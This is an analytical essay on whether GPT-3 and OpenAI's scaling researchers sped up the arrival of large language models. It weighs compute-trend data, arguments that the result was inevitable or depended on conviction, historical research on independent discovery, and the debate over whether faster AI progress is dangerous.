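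Compute did not start to grow faster after 2020, as it might have if GPT-3 had made the whole industry keener to spend. In the 5 November 2026 release of *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months.

The 2024 study tested whether the growth rate had changed. It took the ten largest language models at each date since the Transformer and compared a single straight line with a line allowed to bend once. The bent line fit better in 98% of 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The single line rises about tenfold a year. The bent line flattens to fivefold a year in June 2020, almost exactly when GPT-3 came out, so the leading language models grew more slowly after GPT-3 than before it.

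The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. A version that also lets compute jump up or down at the break fits about equally well and gives growth closer to sevenfold a year after June 2020. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI found no break that fit the data clearly better than steady growth. Compute growth did slow for the largest models of all kinds, but around 2018.

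Epoch AI suggests that language models had been catching up with other kinds of AI. They started small in 2017, so developers could enlarge them quickly with hardware already used elsewhere in the field. By mid-2020, they took as much compute to train as the largest AI systems of any kind. DeepMind's game-playing AlphaStar, for instance, had taken as much compute as the language model Meena. After that, language models could grow only as fast as the largest training runs in general, and that growth required new clusters of chips and more money.

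This explanation doesn't require GPT-3 to have had any effect on other laboratories, but it doesn't exclude one. If GPT-3 caused every later model to arrive six months sooner, the whole curve would shift to the left with the same slope, and a test for a change in slope would find nothing. The lack of acceleration therefore counts only against the stronger claim that GPT-3 permanently raised the industry's growth rate. Even that claim could be true if growth would have slowed much more without GPT-3. Language models had used up their easy gains by 2020, and somebody had to decide that the next step was worth paying for.

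Google's figures are perhaps the best evidence that the effect was modest. The training compute of the largest models from Google and DeepMind grew about fivefold a year from 2012 to 2024. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that this growth had accelerated. Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, was about as large as Google's own history would have predicted, although its estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP looked like a sudden leap. If GPT-3 and ChatGPT had completely changed Google's course, its later models would probably have been well above its old trend. But Epoch AI fitted the trend to years both before and after GPT-3, so it isn't a clean estimate of how Google would have scaled without OpenAI's influence.

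The data are also too rough to reveal a shift of six months. At five times a year, six months of growth is a factor of 2.2:

5^(6/12) ≈ 2.2

Epoch AI labels an entry "confident" if it expects the figure to be right within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but some entries are doubtful enough to matter. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Google's LaMDA at 3.6 × 10²³, although both have 137 billion parameters and FLAN seems to be a further-trained version of the network underlying LaMDA. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, while the ratio in Epoch AI's list is about 1,400.

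Cottier used a 2014 Google translation network, at 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to show that models ten times above the trend were common. In the newer list, the figure for that network is 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly eight times as high. Unless the trend line has also moved up, he probably allowed too little for ambitious developers exceeding the trend, which would mean GPT-3 was less early than he thought.

Better data could improve the estimates only to a point, because there is no second industry without GPT-3 to compare with. A much longer delay is easier to judge, because three years of growth at five times a year is a factor of 125, far larger than the usual errors.

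### Longer guesses

The few later estimates are rougher than Cottier's. In a 2023 online debate about OpenAI's influence, one participant guessed that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and then trained its models on people's preferences. The participant argued that few organisations were in a position to do both, and that fewer still would have done so soon, but admitted to eyeballing the number and asked for better-informed estimates. Another participant thought that Google and others had been only about six months away from releases of their own.

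These guesses conflict less than they seem to because they are about different hypothetical histories. The six-month guess is about the products that followed ChatGPT, in a history where Google had already seen GPT-3 and built PaLM. The guess of three to seven years is for a history without GPT-3 as well.

Part of the disagreement is about what sets the pace of AI. If it is the price of computing, a determined company can get ahead of the trend for a while, but others catch up once chips are cheap enough, and later milestones arrive when they would have anyway. If it is ideas and expensive experiments, an earlier discovery brings forward everything that builds on it. The participant who guessed three to seven years thought the second case was closer to the truth. The long pause after GPT-3 and the steady growth since then fit the first case somewhat better, at least for the size of training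 runs.

GPT-3 seems unlikely to have brought forward a training run of its size by several years. Google used a third as much compute to train Meena in January 2020, and even if training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year, the slowest rate in the table, somebody would have matched GPT-3 before the end of that year. A delay until 2023 would have required growth almost to stop. A delay of several years is easier to imagine for ChatGPT, because Google had a capable chatbot for years and chose not to release it.

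## Three imagined histories: no papers, no group, no OpenAI

A company can go years without pursuing a valuable technology within its reach, as Google did with its chatbot. Two opposing arguments about a world without the originators differ mainly over how often this happens. One is that somebody else would soon have built a model like GPT-3, because so many companies could. The other is that it would have taken a long time, because almost nobody else believed in scaling enough to try.

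### The inevitability argument

The argument for a short delay has four premises:

1. By early 2020 the main ingredients of GPT-3 were public, including the Transformer, the design of GPT-2 and software for splitting a model among many chips.
2. Several companies could easily have paid for the training run.
3. Larger language models had kept outperforming smaller ones.
4. A company that knows how to get a better model, and can profit from it, will pay for it.

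If all four are true, somebody would soon have trained a model of GPT-3's size without OpenAI's help.

The first three are hard to dispute, but the fourth is convincing only for modest steps. In August 2020, a participant in a debate on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, argued that a company needs no theory of intelligence to spend less than $5 million on a better product, and thought Nvidia had trained its 8-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought. But the participant accepted that companies without OpenAI's beliefs would enlarge their models a little with each paper and might take a few years longer. So the argument supports a GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022 better than one in the summer of 2020.

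### The conviction argument

Branwen made the opposite case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*:

1. Before GPT-3, other organisations had the chips, the money and the published methods.
2. None of them trained such a model.
3. What they lacked was enough belief in scaling to pay for the run before anyone knew the result.
4. That belief was rare outside OpenAI.

Without the believers, then, the hardware would have gone unused for a long time. Branwen wrote that rivals could copy everything about OpenAI's approach except "the courage of their convictions", which they could not get with any amount of money or GPUs.

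The essay quotes Sutskever in support. He recalled that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed, but that the field was short of data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. He said conviction "was the missing piece". He seems to have been describing AlexNet, the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, because he mentioned labelled data, which GPT-3 did not need. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each, so a graduate student with enough conviction could go ahead. By 2020 a believer also had to persuade whoever controlled several million dollars' worth of computing. If anything, this makes the argument stronger for GPT-3 than for the case Sutskever had in mind.

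Branwen also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. In his view, the only secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it was possible, and once that was known, capable scientists anywhere could build one within a few years. Wiener's remark explains why people need much less courage after a demonstration than before it, when they hesitate for the reason Sutskever gives. Together, the two remarks suggest that the first giant model would take a long time to appear but the second would follow soon after.

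The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. The GPT-3 paper came out only 15 months after GPT-2 was announced, which is a short period from which to conclude that nobody else would ever have acted. Google also had obstacles besides disbelief. Anyone there who wanted a giant run had to compete with colleagues for chips, and the managers responsible for products worried about embarrassing answers. But the company was willing to pay for a large training run when the result looked useful, as it did with Meena.

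### What Gopher does to Branwen's claim

In the essay, Branwen applied the argument to Google Brain and DeepMind. Branwen conceded that they had the hardware, budgets and people, but said they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Sutskever and Amodei did. Branwen predicted that they would not admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen noted that no new model had come close to GPT-3.

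DeepMind began training Gopher the following month. It had almost certainly been preparing for some time, since it takes time to assemble trillions of tokens and reserve thousands of chips. Branwen had taken a lack of publications as evidence of a lack of effort. The essay includes an example of why this is risky. In 1940 *Scientific American* told its readers not to worry about an atomic bomb, when some physicists had recently stopped publishing and the British bomb project had already begun.

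Gopher disproves the prediction that DeepMind would fail to respond, but it came after GPT-3, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind already believed in scaling. Branwen was probably right about Hassabis on that point, since his founding business plan had dismissed language as a route to intelligence. Branwen's claim fits Google Brain less well. Shazeer and Dean both believed in large networks, but the people who allocated Google's chips didn't agree with one another.

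Branwen later revised the forecast. In a comment from about 2022 under the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Belief in scaling was therefore rare but spread easily. One published result led a laboratory whose leader had doubted the whole approach to start a giant training run in less than six months. Removing the believers would have delayed that run only until somebody else produced a convincing result, which a model much smaller than GPT-3 might have provided.

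### What the history of invention suggests

Sociologists have debated a general form of this question for over a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The telephone is a famous example. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent only hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

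The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples, described in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton also noted that scientists race to publish because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery. In the words of the historian John Hedley Brooke, this suggested to him that single discoveries were "merely forestalled multiples". Merton's theory was something of a multiple itself, since by his own count (1963) scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and many others had been noticing multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

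Almost nothing could refute the claim that discoveries are usually multiples. If two people make a discovery, it counts as a multiple, and if only one does, defenders can say the others gave up when they heard the news. Lists of famous cases don't help much, because nobody compiles a list of the ideas that only one person had. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies, almost all of which had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. This shows that any one of those inventors was replaceable, but not that the inventions came as soon as they could have. (Roughly) Daily, citing the historian Joan Bromberg's book on the laser, reports that the ingredients of the maser, the laser's forerunner, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

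Systematic counts of independent discoveries give much lower figures than the famous lists suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017, a field where researchers deposit nearly every result in one database, found that 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

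Suppose one scientist drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays constant at *p* a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is:

(1 − p)²⁰

If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being found by someone else each year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. More people work on ideas that look important in advance. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance of finding such an idea is 10% a year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas at greatest risk are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect.

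*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports many simultaneous discoveries among papers that won Nobel Prizes. Such papers are not typical, and many addressed problems that whole fields already wanted to solve.

GPT-3 is difficult to place on this scale. Building a somewhat larger language model was an obvious goal by 2020, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce were all doing it. But few people were trying to build one a hundred times larger than GPT-2 to see what it could do, and most researchers recognised the importance of that goal only later, if at all.

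A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose five companies each had a 20% chance per year of making the jump for reasons of their own. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Within two years it rises to 89%. But these figures assume the companies decide independently. If all five shared the same doubts and either all acted or all held back, the chance would be only 20% in one year and 36% in two. The 20% is invented, but the gap between the two results explains much of the disagreement. Supporters of the inevitability argument count the companies that could have acted, while supporters of the conviction argument think those companies mostly shared one opinion.

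### If OpenAI had kept the papers to itself

The closest parallel to the no-papers case is Cavendish's unpublished work, though Cavendish did not sell access to his discoveries. OpenAI announced its product in June 2020, and by mid-July outsiders were posting code written by GPT-3 on Twitter. If OpenAI had launched the product without publishing either paper, every rival would still have learned that such a model was possible, within weeks of when they actually did. By Wiener's reasoning, that was the most valuable piece of information.

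Without the papers, AI21 and Meta would have needed more trial runs to find a design and training settings, since they relied on the ones OpenAI published. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known how many parameters its model had or how much text it had been trained on, although people might have made a rough guess from its speed and price. DeepMind would have needed the papers less, because it already had staff who wanted larger language models and knew how OpenAI worked. The delay would probably have been a few months for DeepMind, and perhaps somewhat longer for companies with less experience.

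In a stricter version of this case, OpenAI hides the model as well. On the inevitability view, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google continue with their own larger models, and one of them reaches GPT-3's size after a year or two, whereas on the conviction view they stop somewhere around 20 or 30 billion parameters because nobody can say what more would bring. But the secret would have been hard to keep, because the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, Microsoft had provided the computers, and people regularly moved between the laboratories. Rivals would have learned much of what they needed to know from even a vague rumour that OpenAI had trained an enormous model and thought it worth hiding.

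### If the originators had worked elsewhere

The conviction argument is weaker than it looks in the no-group case because Sutskever, its strongest example, would still have been at OpenAI. He believed in scale before there were any scaling curves for language models, and by most accounts Altman and Brockman agreed with him. Radford had already built the first GPT, and Microsoft's billion dollars was meant largely for computing. OpenAI itself is therefore the organisation most likely to have acted on the scaling hypothesis.

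Without the group, OpenAI would have lacked Kaplan and McCandlish's forecast, Amodei's direction, and Brown and Mann, who did much of the engineering. Someone who believes in scaling can still enlarge a model without a forecast, but has less reason to go straight from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion. OpenAI might have tried 15 or 20 billion first and used the results to choose the next size.

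We can roughly estimate how long such caution would have delayed GPT-3. If Cottier's guess is right, OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, about eight months after announcing GPT-2 in February. At the same pace, one intermediate model would have delayed GPT-3 by about eight months, and two by about sixteen. The actual delay could have been shorter, because an intermediate model takes less time to train, or longer, because OpenAI would have had fewer experienced engineers. GPT-2 might also have been weaker or later, since Amodei was one of its authors.

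A smaller model of 20 billion parameters that learned tasks from examples would then have impressed rivals less than GPT-3 did, but it would still have given them a reason to build larger ones.

The originators would have taken their ideas with them, too. At Google, Kaplan's curves could have provided a reason to expect that a model with 100 billion parameters would be worth its cost, which Shazeer's 2018 slides lacked. The originators would also have had to compete for chips like everyone else there. Google might well have built the first giant model in this history, but the originators might also have produced an admired paper and been refused the computers.

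### If there had been no OpenAI

Without OpenAI, the believers would still have existed but would have been scattered. Sutskever might have stayed at Google with Shazeer. Legg was at DeepMind, and Amodei and his colleagues could have been almost anywhere. OpenAI put several such people in one place, under managers who agreed with them, and then gave them about half of its computing power. No other laboratory had that combination, so the conviction argument is most persuasive in this case.

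The inevitability argument is also weaker without OpenAI, because the seemingly steady growth in model size in 2019 was partly a response to the company. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model was essentially an enlarged GPT-2, and Shazeer based his plan for a supercomputer on the first GPT. Google could still have reached similar designs by itself, because it had the Transformer and people who thought that predicting text might be enough.

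If somebody had still reached 17 billion parameters in February 2020, the record would have reached 175 billion in mid-2021 at the actual pace of growth. If less competition had halved that pace, it would have taken until the end of 2022. Starting from a smaller model would have added a few more months. A delay of one to three years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a model of GPT-3's size, with Google as the most likely builder.

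Without OpenAI, the public would probably have waited longer for a product built on a giant language model. Google would have had such a model in its laboratory, but it had a search business to protect and would have had no competitor forcing it to release one. Microsoft might eventually have become that competitor, but its own technology chief said it was years behind.

### Whether unused hardware would have shortened the wait

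A delay need not be permanent. While nobody is building giant models, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the hardware overhang grows and people need less conviction to try building one. In the August 2020 debate, Branwen described a trade-off between resources and fanaticism, in which more expensive experiments need more fanatical supporters.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* traces this idea back to Moravec. In 1998 he complained that AI had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years. Supercomputers powerful enough for much better programs existed, but their owners reserved them for physics, so AI researchers had to wait until the same power was cheap. Peter Norvig, later a well-known AI researcher, ran into this lack of computing power as a graduate student at Berkeley around 1981. After a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, he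 and his fellow students built one and gave it a real problem. It ran overnight and for another day without finding an answer, so they gave up. By Branwen's estimate, a GPU from 2020 could have done the calculation in less than a thousandth of a second.

That overhang lasted for decades, which seems to favour the conviction argument. But by 2020 managers needed much less faith to approve the next large network, because neural networks, which had few successes in the 1980s and 1990s, had already transformed image recognition, translation and Go.

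Branwen also cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every 16 months. Starting from Branwen's price of $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, we can work out when an equally good model would have become cheap enough for a company that refused to spend more than a fixed sum:

months to wait = 16 × log₂($5 million / largest sum the company will pay)

| Largest sum anyone would approve | Wait after May 2020 | Date |
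|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 16 months | September 2021 |
| $1.8 million | 24 months | May 2022 |
| $1 million | 37 months | June 2023 |
| $500,000 | 53 months | October 2024 |

The second row is roughly what Meena's training would have cost at the same price per unit of compute. So even if nobody at Google had become more enthusiastic about scale, the company could have had a model as good as GPT-3 for the price of Meena by about May 2022. Actual prices seem to have fallen faster, judging by Cottier's figures for GPT-3 and Meta's copy. But people working on large models found some of the savings, and would have had less reason to look for them without GPT-3.

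The falling price limits how long the first giant model could have been delayed, but it doesn't force anyone to build one. Andy Jones (2020), a machine-learning researcher, learned this from a failed forecast in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post he wrote that July as demonstrations of GPT-3 were spreading. He used "overhang" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean that people could already build AI that transforms society but had not realised it. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. A model a hundred times larger might cost $1 billion, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft could afford, since together they spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size within months.

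Nine months later he wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He had assumed that GPT-3 had shaken other people as much as it had shaken him, and persuading the people with the budgets proved much harder than he had expected. By later estimates, GPT-4 used over sixty times as much compute as GPT-3, and Google's Gemini Ultra, which used over a hundred times as much, came only in December 2023. An overhang can evidently last for years even after a striking demonstration, at least when closing it costs a billion dollars instead of a few million.

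Once somebody did start, catching up could have been quick. With spare hardware available, language models had grown about tenfold a year in compute before mid-2020, against fivefold afterwards. Suppose that without the originators the whole series had started *d* years late but then grown tenfold a year until it met the actual trend. The gap would begin as a factor of 5ᵈ and halve every year, so the time needed to close it would be:

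d × log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3d

A delay of one year would then have disappeared in a little over two.

The falling cost of computing could have erased much of a delay in reaching GPT-3, but it would have done less to erase a delay in the spending that followed ChatGPT, from about 2022. Jones calculated that GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several projects a hundred times larger would have exhausted the supply. He also pointed out that connecting 500 chips is very different from connecting 500,000. Companies later solved these problems by ordering far more chips and building new data centres, because they expected large models to make money. If nobody had seen a reason to build that hardware, there would have been none sitting unused.

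### The charge of speeding up a dangerous technology

For people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, any speed-up matters because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. Hoffman made an early version of this criticism of OpenAI as a whole in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that its founders had taken up a warning about rushing ahead with AI and responded by creating another laboratory to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, later wrote more harshly that OpenAI's launch had a "huge negative impact" that made everything else its founders had done negligible by comparison.

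A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's remark, gave a version that applies more directly to the originators. The participant argued that OpenAI had made scaling laws and the GPT method public, which gave other companies a reason to enter the field and showed investors a way to profit. As a result, more parties would have to agree if the world ever needed to slow down. The participant accepted that this would presumably have happened eventually, but wrote that "OpenAI made it happen faster."

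The most interesting reply from OpenAI's defenders is that the overhang was a reason to go early. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources than OpenAI. If DeepMind had been first to discover that scaling works, it might have built dangerous systems much sooner after the discovery, leaving less time for anyone to react. On this view, using up the spare hardware in 2020 made later progress more gradual. GPT-3 also gave safety researchers a real system to study, and Jones himself changed careers to work on AI safety because of it.

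This reply is reasonable for a model that used chips already on the market. It is less convincing for what came next, because GPT-3 and its successors also led companies to build enormous amounts of new hardware. Jones's experience also offers only modest support, since he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything as he had.

Others answer that the race would have happened anyway. One commenter doubted that laboratories would have cooperated for long even without OpenAI, given the money and power at stake. Another participant in the 2020 debate thought it better for OpenAI to reach general intelligence in 2024 than for someone else to do so in 2026, assuming the other developer would be less careful. That assumption became harder to defend when the originators left, partly over safety, and started a competitor. The originators could reply that having a careful laboratory at the front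 is worth some extra competition, but that benefit is even harder to estimate than the speed-up.

People also disagree about whether faster AI progress is worse. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, used a survey of researchers to compare the risks from AI with other threats to human survival, and found that speeding up AI could easily reduce the total danger. If advanced AI eventually protects people from other catastrophes, getting it sooner means fewer years of exposure to them. But GiveWell stressed that the result depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well, and that other plausible values reverse it.

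According to Shevlane, OpenAI's staff delayed both 2020 papers partly because they feared encouraging a race. Publishing after foreseeing the harm makes the charge against them more serious, though their concern also mitigates it by showing that they were not simply careless. An OpenAI employee of more than five years who joined the LessWrong discussion welcomed public debate about whether the company was increasing the risk, and admitted to having felt "deeply uncomfortable and anxious" about such conversations countless times.

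If giant language models were about to appear anyway, the originators deserve little blame for accelerating them and little credit for foreseeing them. They deserve more of both if almost nobody else would have made the bet. They had the most control over whether to publish the papers, but withholding those while OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 would probably have delayed the spread of the scaling hypothesis by only a few months. A longer delay would have required them not to build the model, or to persuade OpenAI not to show it to anyone.
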